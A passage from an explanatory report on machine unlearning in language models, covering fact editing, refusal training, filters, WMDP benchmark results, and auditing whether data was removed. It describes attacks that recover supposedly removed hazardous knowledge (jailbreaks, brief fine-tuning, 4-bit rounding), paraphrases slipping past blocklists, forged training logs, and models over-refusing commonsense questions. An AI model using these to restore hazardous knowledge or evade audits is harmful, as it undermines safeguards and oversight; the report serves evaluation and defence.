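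Dang, Nguyen and colleagues later replaced the random target with a meaningful one, steering activations on hazardous text toward a direction associated with truthful statements. Zephyr's accuracy on the weapons-related questions fell from 54 to 28 percent, almost as far as with a random target, and its score on a separate multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39 to 45 percent. Using other directions as targets changed how the model judged the mood of movie reviews. The researchers present this as both a possible tool and a hidden risk, since whoever performs the unlearning could change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects without disclosing it.

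Another group of methods restricts how the weights may change. ReGLU, one of the methods in the survey by Xu and colleagues, puts the change into small add-on matrices and keeps it away from directions that the model uses for retained material. Combined with gradient difference, it reduced Zephyr's average score on the biology and cybersecurity questions to 35 percent, compared with 38 percent for a competing method. RMU had averaged about 30 percent on the same model in 2024, though the setups may have differed. LAU addresses another weakness, which is that disturbing a model's activations can bring the knowledge back. The developer alternates between searching for disturbances that do this and training the model to resist them. This takes more computation, and a model that resists the disturbances used in training may not resist others.

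### Rewriting one association

An engineer who wants to change only Edda's address, and not her profession, can try to find where the model recalls the address. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a technique called causal tracing to look for such places. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a factual sentence and recorded its activations. They then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from recalling the fact. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring the original activations at a different point each time, to see which points brought back the right answer.

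Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single point in the fifteenth layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward module, a component that processes each token separately. This is good evidence that the module takes part in recalling facts, but that one point accounts for less than half of the lost probability.

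Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats a table of weights $W$ in one such module as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that stands for the subject, and multiplying it by $W$ gives a value that carries what the model associates with that subject. To move Edda from Leeds to York, an engineer would take three steps:

1. Run the model on "Edda Varley" after about 50 short random openings, and average the activations at the end of her name. This gives her key $k_*$.
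2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model say "York" when asked where she lives, while its continuation of "Edda Varley is a" stays the same. This second condition is meant to keep her a dentist.
3. Change $W$ so that her key now leads to the new value.

The last step needs no training, because a formula gives the answer directly:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

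The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces and helps keep the edit from affecting other stored facts. The researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, but this guarantee covers only one key in one layer, so other parts of the model may still connect Edda with Leeds.

The same formula explains why edits can spill over. For any other key $k$, the layer's output shifts by

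$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

If the fraction is zero for another person's key, nothing changes for that person. If it is 0.1, their output shifts by a tenth as much as Edda's did. ROME also works in only one direction, so changing the answer to "Where does Edda Varley live?" does not necessarily change the answer to "Which dentists live in Leeds?"

Editing facts one after another with ROME quickly damages a model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which makes thousands of changes at once. The engineer puts the new keys side by side in a table $K_1$ and records in $R$ how far the layer's present output is from each desired value. The change to the weights is then

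$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ represents the associations already in the layer and holds the change back to protect them. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the third layer closes a sixth of the gap between the present and desired activations, the fourth closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the eighth closes the rest.

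After MEMIT made 10,000 edits at once, GPT-J gave the new answer 97 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time when the researchers rephrased the question. Its accuracy on unrelated facts, which was only 27 percent before the edits, hardly changed. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, accuracy on unrelated facts was below 1 percent. But a real company would receive requests over months, and MEMIT does less well when applied repeatedly. In a test with 2,000 separate edits, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that the model's answers about neighboring facts got steadily worse.

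Newer methods try to prevent this by allowing only changes that have no effect on protected keys. In symbols, $\Delta k = 0$ for every such $k$, and mathematicians call the set of changes that satisfy this a null space. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit* (2026), AlphaEdit adds this kind of explicit constraint, which MEMIT lacks. With a complete list of the keys to protect, the constraint would guarantee that their values stay the same. Engineers have only a sample, so a little of each edit leaks into other knowledge, and the leaks add up. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) controls the leakage, takes earlier edits into account when making the next one, and reports better results than previous methods over very long series of edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists two more methods from the same year that extend the approach to long series.

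PISCES is better suited to deleting a fact without replacing it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into recognizable features, to find the directions in the feed-forward weights that correspond to a concept. It then edits those directions. Xu and colleagues report that it spared unrelated knowledge better than the methods compared with it, and that the concept was harder to restore by retraining. PISCES does not change weights outside the feed-forward modules, and it can only edit concepts that the autoencoder's features capture. The autoencoder is much less likely to have a feature for Edda than for Harry Potter.

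### Refusals and filters

Refusal training teaches a model what to say in place of an unwanted answer. In its simplest form, the developer pairs questions the model should not answer with a reply such as "I don't know," and trains on the pairs in the ordinary way. A related technique, direct preference optimization, uses a preferred and a rejected reply to each question. Training makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the original model. For Edda, "I don't know where she lives" would be the preferred reply and "Leeds" the rejected one. NPO is the same technique without the preferred reply.

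The method takes little compute, and a polite refusal is better for users than gibberish. But the model can learn to refuse too broadly. In the TOFU experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models trained either way began to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. The fact may also stay in the weights.

Supporters of unlearning have presented it as an alternative to refusal training. The Center for AI Safety wrote on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark* that existing safeguards only teach a model to refuse, while unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether." The page was describing CUT, the first version of the method that became RMU. The research paper is more cautious, acknowledging that RMU changes only three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it." A 2026 variant called ReVa combines the two approaches, using an unlearning method to produce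 refusals by steering the model's activations toward a direction associated with refusing.

Output filters work regardless of what the model has learned to say. If a blocklist contains "Edda Varley" and "Leeds," the software can block any answer that includes both, and that combination will never reach a user as long as every answer passes through the filter. The guarantee covers only those words, so an answer that used "a large city in West Yorkshire" instead of "Leeds" would get through. A classifier can judge meaning and might catch that phrase, but classifiers miss some answers they should block and block some they should allow, so the operator gives up the guarantee to get wider coverage.

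More elaborate controls work while the model is answering. Lizzo and Heck describe a system called SERAC that stores corrections in a separate memory. When a question concerns one of them, a second model answers it using the stored correction, and the main model handles everything else. Another method, unlearning from logit difference, uses an assistant model that the developer has trained to remember the forbidden material. Both models give each possible next word a score, and the software subtracts the assistant's scores from the main model's. If the main model gives "Leeds" 6 and "York" 3, and the assistant gives them 5 and 1, "Leeds" ends up with 1 and "York" with 2, so "York" now ranks higher.

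An operator can add, correct or withdraw these controls in minutes, which is useful when a court changes its ruling. But the operator has to run extra software for every question, and assistant models and blocklists both contain the information they are meant to hide.

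## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone: the experiments

An approximate method can stop a chatbot from answering "Leeds" and still leave Edda Varley's address in its weights. Researchers check for this by trying to recover the answer: they write hostile prompts, read the model's internal activity, round off its weights or train it a little further. Much of this work uses weapons-related knowledge, for which a public test has existed since 2024.

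### The WMDP benchmark

Academics and technical consultants wrote the multiple-choice questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). A public list of questions about building a weapon would help people build one, so the questions instead cover what a person would need to learn first, closely related topics, and single components of an attack. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not necessarily make it dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

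To check whether the proxy works, *The WMDP Benchmark* also tested models on 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish. The models' accuracy on these questions was close to their accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

The first results looked very good. An early version of RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations, lowered the score of Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, from 76 to 31 percent on the biology questions and from 46 to 29 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Random guessing would give a score of 25 percent. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 73 to 69 percent.

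The team also looked for hidden knowledge. It used half of the questions to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the activations at one layer. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. The team then ran an automatic search for text that defeats a model's safeguards. The search broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. The team concluded that its method did not merely hide the information.

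Neither the automatic search nor the probe is strong evidence that the knowledge is gone. The search used only one question from each subject. A probe reads activations, and RMU scrambles the activations on hazardous text, so a probe may find nothing there even if the weights still hold the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) that probes failed on RMU models even though people could extract the information with handwritten jailbreaks.

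### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test that retrains a model without teaching it the answers it will be tested on. They start with facts that the unlearning should have removed, chosen so that knowing some of them does not help in guessing the rest. An attacker retrains the model on four fifths of these facts, and the researchers then test it only on the remaining fifth. If accuracy on that fifth rises, the information must already have been in the weights.

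Their definition of removal is strict. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning and $Y$ the answer to a question. The method has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. After perfect removal, nobody could work out from the weights whether the right answer was 1948 or 1949.

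The main experiments used the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers tested three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the final questions. The researchers applied gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, limiting the strength of each so that the model lost no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on other material.

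Gradient difference and RMU lowered the scores as intended, and training on wrong answers lowered them less. After retraining, every unlearned model reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because some right answers are lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80 percent, for example, an 88 percent recovery would be a score of about 70. Subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing from both scores gives a recovery of about 83 percent. Retraining brought back most of the dates even when the researchers turned RMU up so far that accuracy on other material dropped to 25 percent.

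The result was different for facts the researchers had taught the model themselves. They invented people with random birth years and briefly trained the model on them before unlearning. The recovery rate remained high after RMU, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers it stayed below 35 percent, not far above chance. This was only one dataset, but it supports the suspicion that TOFU and similar benchmarks, which also use recently taught facts, make unlearning look more durable than it is.

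Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a failed attack would not prove removal, because a model could store each fact in a different place. They tried to create a difficult case of this kind by teaching a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearning some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. They therefore knew that the information was still there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, while accuracy on other people's birthdays stayed at 82 percent. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83 percent. The test does not extend to skills such as writing computer code, because nobody can divide them into independent facts.

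### Relearning from public text

An attacker may not have any of the removed material, so Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on harmless public text about related subjects. For the weapons questions, they used general background from public articles and made sure it contained no direct answers. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. In one set of tests, Zephyr scored 5.9 before unlearning, 1.7 after unlearning with gradient ascent and 5.2 after relearning. When NPO was the unlearning method, the score fell to 1.0 and rose to 5.1 after relearning.

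The grader scored answers for relevance, so a model that produces gibberish gets a 1 whatever it knows. Some of the rise may therefore come from recovered fluency. Their experiment with *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* avoids this problem because it tested for the novel's exact wording, which even a fluent model cannot guess. They made a Llama 2 model memorize an excerpt, applied unlearning, and then trained it on general facts about three of the characters, written by GPT-4. The model went back to reproducing much of the novel's wording, especially after gradient ascent or NPO, although the new training text contained none of it.

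A smaller experiment suggests why this happens. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark," and then unlearned the lists until the pair never appeared. They retrained the model on text that always stopped at "Anthony." When the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, it came back in every test after 17 training steps. With three appearances, it came back in 23 percent of tests, and with one, it never did. They argue that unlearning makes each word less likely but leaves the association between the words in place, so reviving one word revives the other.

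Researchers still disagree about which texts have this effect. Hu and colleagues found that related text worked better than unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that a shared topic plays only a limited role and that similar sentence structure matters more. It reports that breaking up the uniform sentence patterns in the forget set makes relearning harder and unlearning faster. If that holds up, developers could make unlearning more durable by preparing the forget set differently.

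The attack had limits in 2024 as well, and it worked less well after deeper unlearning. After RMU, the models easily regained their multiple-choice scores, but Hu and colleagues could not get them to complete sentences about the removed material. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs explanations, so an attacker may gain less than a recovered multiple-choice score suggests.

### Rounding the weights

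Removed knowledge can also return without any training. Companies and hobbyists routinely use quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. With $N$ bits per weight, the software rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

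Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200 and unlearning has moved another weight from 3 to 5. Storing the group in 8 bits rounds weights to multiples of about 1.6, so 3 becomes 3.1, 5 becomes 4.7, and the change survives. With 4 bits, weights are rounded to multiples of 25, so both values become 0 and the change is lost.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearning is especially vulnerable to quantization, which rounds a model's weights, because developers change the weights very little to avoid damaging the model. Common unlearning benchmarks use step sizes at least 30 times smaller than the peak used to train Llama 3. The team tested versions of gradient ascent and NPO on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. When the method also tried to protect other abilities, models kept an average of 21 percent of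 the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

The scores below show how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on other text | 13.0 | 75.6 |
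| NPO with further training on retained text | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent with further training on retained text | 0.0 | 17.9 |

At full precision, the third model looks almost exactly like one that never trained on the novels, but after rounding it looks much more like the original. Because this requires no attack, a company could unlearn a book, pass a test and then restore much of the text by compressing the model for phones. It should therefore test the version it releases.

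### Why a fair test needs a control

The second row of that table is the most informative because it shows that rounding does not bring back the text in a model that never learned it. Relearning tests need this kind of control even more, because a model trained on a lot of biology can quickly learn a missing fact from a few pages, whether or not it had learned that fact before. The number of training steps needed to get an answer back therefore does not establish that the answer was hidden rather than erased.

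A fair comparison gives the same extra training to the unlearned model and to a control that never trained on the material. If $A_u(k)$ and $A_c(k)$ are their accuracies after $k$ steps, the evidence of hidden knowledge is the difference:

$$E(k) = A_u(k) - A_c(k)$$

Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 28 to 60 percent. If a control model that never learned the facts reaches only 33 percent with the same retraining, most of the knowledge was still hidden in the unlearned model. If the control reaches 58 percent, the retraining taught nearly all of it. Deeb and Roger ran this kind of check on their invented birthdays. A model that had never learned them scored at most 31 percent after retraining on the other birthdays, so the retraining itself taught very little about the ones being tested.

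Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the data can change the conclusion about whether unlearning failed. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, studied image classifiers that had unlearned a whole category of pictures. They tried to restore the category by adjusting only the final layer, using artificial data and no real pictures. Several unlearning methods were easy to reverse. For some of these, the category came back more readily than in a model retrained without it. For the rest, the attack worked about as well on the retrained model, so its success is not evidence that unlearning failed.

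A control can also reveal traces that ordinary tests miss. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, altered the removed pictures too slightly for a person to notice. In one test on a standard set of small photographs, over 7 percent of the removed pictures showed what they call residual knowledge, meaning that the unlearned classifier still recognized altered versions that a retrained one got wrong. The test used image classifiers, so the percentage can't be assumed to hold for chatbots.

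The right control depends on the goal of unlearning. If the goal is to remove the influence of certain documents, the control is a model retrained without them. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that this model may still contain some of the same information. A test for weapons-related knowledge therefore needs a control model trained without any material on the subject.

The choice matters in the Harry Potter experiment too. The control, a model trained without the novels, scored 29 out of 100 on questions about the books. The four models unlearned with methods meant to protect other abilities scored 3 to 15, so unlearning had lowered their scores more than removing the novels would. After 4-bit rounding, they scored 32 to 35, compared with 24 for the control and 37 for the original model.

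Controls take little compute for image classifiers and for facts added in a short round of training. For facts learned in pretraining, a developer has to pretrain a second model without those facts, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Most experiments on large language models have no such control and rely on other evidence that the extra training did not teach the answers.

### Eight methods compared

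Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make a Llama 3 chatbot with 8 billion weights unlearn hazardous biology, saved the model at several stages, and tested 65 versions against 11 attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's activations or weights.

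They chose the best version from each method with a score that rewards forgetting and subtracts damage:

$$S = \frac{(W - W') - (G - G')}{W - 0.25}$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are the WMDP biology scores before and after unlearning, $G$ and $G'$ are the corresponding combined scores on three tests of general ability, and 0.25 is the score expected from guessing. A perfect method gets 1. Representation rerouting, which redirects the model's activations on hazardous text, lowered the WMDP score by 44 percentage points and general ability by about 1, so it gets $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45$, or 0.96. ELM, which trains a model toward the answers it would give if it had learned little about the subject, gets 0.95.

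The table gives percentages, except for the conversation test, which runs to 10.

| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best attack on the model | General knowledge | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
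| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 7.8 |

The two methods with the highest scores did not prevent the knowledge from being recovered. ELM returned to the original model's score, and representation rerouting came within a few points of it. For every method that left the model usable, Che and colleagues could regain more than 30 points with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. RMU with adversarial training, which prepares a model to resist disturbances to its activations, did worse under attack than plain RMU. TAR, designed to resist further training, was the most resistant to attack but left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

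Hidden knowledge explains the higher scores after retraining much better than fresh learning does. A single training step on 64 examples raised the scores by over 25 points for six of the eight methods, which is implausibly fast for learning specialist biology from nothing. The experiment doesn't fully rule out fresh learning, because the comparison includes no model that never learned the biology, and some of the retraining used papers from the forget set.

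The results for prompt attacks are more encouraging, since none brought any of the unlearned models above 39 percent. Unlearning may therefore be a useful extra barrier for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and does not let customers fine-tune it, even though the knowledge remains. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and untried prompts may work better. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning to estimate this risk. On 64 of the 65 versions, the stronger of their two main fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The number fell to 60 when the UK AI Security Institute added a private attack of its own.

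### Attempts at real removal

The best evidence against pessimism about unlearning comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first trained a model to imitate the answers of another model that had never been trained on the unwanted information. A few steps of further training brought the information back. Two models can give the same answers with very different weights, and the imitating model's weights still contained the information.

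They then reversed the imitation, using an unlearned model as the teacher and training a new student, with random starting weights, to copy its answers. The student acquired the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. Companies already use this method, called distillation, to make smaller models from larger ones. Because the student starts with no hidden knowledge and can learn only what the teacher's answers reveal, there is good reason to expect real removal, provided that those answers don't leak the material.

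Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which takes less. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model and trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. They report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. Adding more noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but leaves more of the model to repair, so the method is a compromise between editing a model and replacing it. A company that already plans to distill its model could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

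Other researchers also try to move the weights further from where they started. According to Dehghani and colleagues, Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers could regain individual pictures they had unlearned after further training on the retained pictures alone. Siddiqui and colleagues' remedy, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), is weight-space regularization, which adds a term to the training objective to control how the weights change. Because the finding comes from image classifiers, it is unclear how well this remedy would work for facts that a language model learned in pretraining. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends the weights with random ones. Too much blending would turn the model back into an untrained network, so the process has to stop in time to preserve other abilities.

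Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, make the boldest recent claim. They argue that ordinary unlearning takes a shortcut: weights that previously had nothing to do with an unwanted answer start to suppress it, while the weights that produce it stay intact. Further training then easily upsets the suppressors. Their method, FDCU, tries to block the shortcut by multiplying each weight's update by

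$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha f}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\beta h}$$

where $f$ is high for weights that matter to general knowledge, and $h$ is 1 for weights that were not helping to produce the unwanted answer and 0 for the others. They set $\beta$ to 20, so updates to the potential suppressors shrink to about 5 percent of their normal size. When they left out this second factor in a test of harmful requests, a small model refused about as often as before, but after retraining its refusal rate fell to 81 percent instead of 89. That supports their explanation.

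On the Llama 3 chatbot, the WMDP biology score was 31.9 percent after FDCU and 32.5 percent after the model was then retrained on a fifth of the forget set. After gradient ascent, the same retraining raised the score from 37.6 to 52.4 percent. But the retraining was too mild to be a strong test of erasure. It raised ELM's score only from 32 to 41 percent, whereas Che and colleagues had already shown that ELM is reversible by raising its score on the same chatbot from 24 to 71 percent. The WMDP results also lack a control model that never learned the material. Li and colleagues have shown that FDCU resists light retraining better than most of its rivals, but not that the knowledge is gone. An earlier method called CIR resisted retraining almost as well.

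Not all of the newest methods aim at this problem. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly better general knowledge, on models with 1.3 billion and 7 billion weights. It measures forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, the same test that RMU passed in 2024. Lizzo and Heck still list resistance to relearning among the field's open problems.

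The evidence also comes from fairly small models. Li and colleagues included a fairly recent model, Qwen-3, but only in a version with 8 billion weights, and the largest model in any of the WMDP experiments described here is Yi-34B from 2023. Companies now sell far more capable systems, which might store knowledge in more places or infer a missing fact more easily from what remains. Either would make removal harder, and extrapolating from small models can't settle whether this happens.

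### Damage to other abilities

In the comparison by Che and colleagues, unlearning one area of biology lowered the Llama chatbot's general-knowledge score by between 1 and 12 points. Multiple-choice tests can miss worse damage. After unlearning by gradient difference, the model still answered 52 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, but its conversation score fell from 7.8 to 1.3 out of 10. A court or customer who saw only the multiple-choice result would think the model still worked.

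The WMDP team had seen similar failures in 2024, when one older method reduced Zephyr's conversation score from 7.3 to 1.0. The team also decided not to try unlearning chemistry because it was unsure the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Making removal more durable tends to do more damage to the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues proposed protecting unlearned models from rounding by making much larger updates, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text. With one version of gradient ascent, this lowered the 4-bit score for reproducing the novels from 18 to 0. But the same model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35 to 0.2 percent, and its score on trivia questions from 6.7 to zero. With NPO the side effects were smaller, though the results varied a lot with the settings.

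FDCU appears to do less damage. Its WMDP version lowered general-knowledge scores by less than 1 point on two Qwen models and by about 4 points on Llama 3, from 66.6 to 62.8 percent. Those drops came from removing two subjects once. A developer who receives requests every month would have to repeat the procedure on a model already changed by earlier rounds, and these experiments do not measure how the damage adds up.

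## Proving to a regulator or court that something was removed

In these experiments, researchers could inspect a model's internals and train it further. A regulator or court usually has only the developer's account and perhaps a chance to query the finished model. Suppose Edda Varley asks a developer to remove her web page from a model, and the developer says it has. The developer could support that claim with the new weights, records of how it produced them, or test results.

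### Why weights alone prove nothing

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that inspecting a model's new weights cannot show whether a document was removed, because training with the document and training without it can produce the same weights. The paper compares a model to a Lego castle made of bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in it.

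This can happen because training software processes examples in batches and adjusts the weights by the average of what the examples in a batch call for. In a batch of 1,000, Edda's page contributes a thousandth of the average, and a batch without her page may produce almost the same adjustment. Let $\hat{g}$ be the adjustment from one random batch, $\mu$ the average over all the data, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the adjustments from single examples and $b$ the batch size. Then

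$$\Pr\big(\lVert \hat{g} - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at least 90 percent of batches of 1,000 land within 0.1 of the average. With batches of 10,000, at least 99 percent do.

A dishonest developer can exploit this. Suppose a regulator asks for the training log, which lists the batch used in each step and the resulting weights. The regulator can repeat some of the steps and check that the weights match, allowing for small differences between computers. Wherever a batch contained Edda's page, the developer finds a batch without it that gives nearly the same weights, and lists that one instead. The log then passes the check, although the model has not changed.

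Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on single training steps of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew random batches of about 1,000 images, kept the best match, and got the discrepancy down to about one millionth. They conclude that an outsider can check only whether a developer ran a particular procedure, and has to audit the procedure to do so.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, think forging is easier to catch than this suggests. They prove that the data points able to imitate a given adjustment become very rare as the permitted discrepancy $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Under fairly general conditions, these points occupy a volume at most on the order of $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 20, cutting $\varepsilon$ to a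 tenth shrinks this limit ten-billionfold. A forger would then need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. They also cite experiments in which forged batches usually left errors larger than those from the ordinary randomness of training.

The two results are compatible because the chance of catching a forgery depends heavily on how much discrepancy the auditor tolerates. An auditor who accepts a discrepancy of one ten-thousandth could be fooled with ordinary images, at least on the digit network, but one who can repeat each step almost exactly has a good chance of noticing. Differences between processors limit how strict the auditor can be. The digit experiment also does not show how easily someone could forge the log of a large language model.

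### Proving that a computation took place

Cryptography provides a stricter record. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without disclosing the data. The system includes defenses against two published forging methods.

Thudi and colleagues had warned that a proof of the computation is not enough, because a developer could work out the forged batches first and then truthfully prove that it trained on them. The auditor therefore also needs to know where the data came from. They add that checking such proofs would probably cost too much for an ordinary user, though a regulator could do it on users' behalf.

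### Guessing what was in the training data

An outsider without records has to test the model. The usual test is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behavior whether a particular record was in its training data. In its simplest form, the test relies on models' tendency to be more confident about examples they trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work against classifiers trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of the study's datasets came from hospital discharges, where merely being in the data is sensitive.

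Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, works badly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried it on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that it barely beat guessing in most settings. They explain that training goes through an enormous dataset only a few times, so one document leaves little trace, and that texts outside the dataset share a lot of wording with texts inside it. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used a much stronger test, which compares the model with many others trained for the purpose, but under typical training conditions it still scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

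In court, the rate of false alarms matters more than an overall score. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports how many training texts a test catches when it wrongly flags 1 percent of other texts. On one of the Pythia models, a family built for research, a version of the paper's method caught 1.1 percent of ordinary web pages and 55 percent of code files. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two rates:

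$$\frac{\Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{in the data})}{\Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{not in the data})}$$

The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 1.1 for web pages, so a judge who starts at 50 percent should move to about 53 percent. For code files it is about 55, and the judge should move to 98 percent. But some of the success on code may come from differences between the two sets of files. A "blind" baseline, which ignores the model, scored 0.79 on the overall scale, compared with 0.85 for the method.

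A company could also dispute the test's false alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that measuring this rate properly would require models like the one in dispute that never trained on the text, which outsiders cannot produce. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag records that merely resemble training records. It describes a scenario in which an investigator presents such a test to a jury and the company discredits it by demonstrating these mistakes.

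Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend evidence with a known error rate, such as a canary, which is an unusual text planted in the data. For example, a writer could pick one of 1,000 equally odd sentences at random and publish only that one. A model that was not trained on that sentence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than the other 999. The researchers also accept watermarked data and training text extracted from the model as sound evidence.

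These techniques are designed to prove that a company used someone's data, and they are much weaker as proof of deletion. If a test could not detect Edda's page before the deletion, its failure to detect the page afterwards is not evidence that the page was removed. A developer could also pass the test by suppressing only the canary. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites work showing that a dishonest provider can cheat checks based on planted data.

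### When the average looks right

An unlearning method passes a test if nobody can tell whether the model has unlearned a record or was never trained on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, found that researchers commonly tested all records with the same rule, which can hide failures. Suppose models trained without two photographs label the first correctly with 90 percent confidence and the second with 30 percent. After unlearning, a model labels both with 60 percent confidence. The average is still 60 percent, but a tester who knows the expected confidence for each photograph will notice that both are wrong.

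Their stronger test works out that expectation for every record. The tester trains many models that have unlearned the record and many that never had it, and fits a bell curve to the scores in each group. If the model in dispute gives the record a score $o$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the record is

$$p = \frac{N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2) + N(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)}$$

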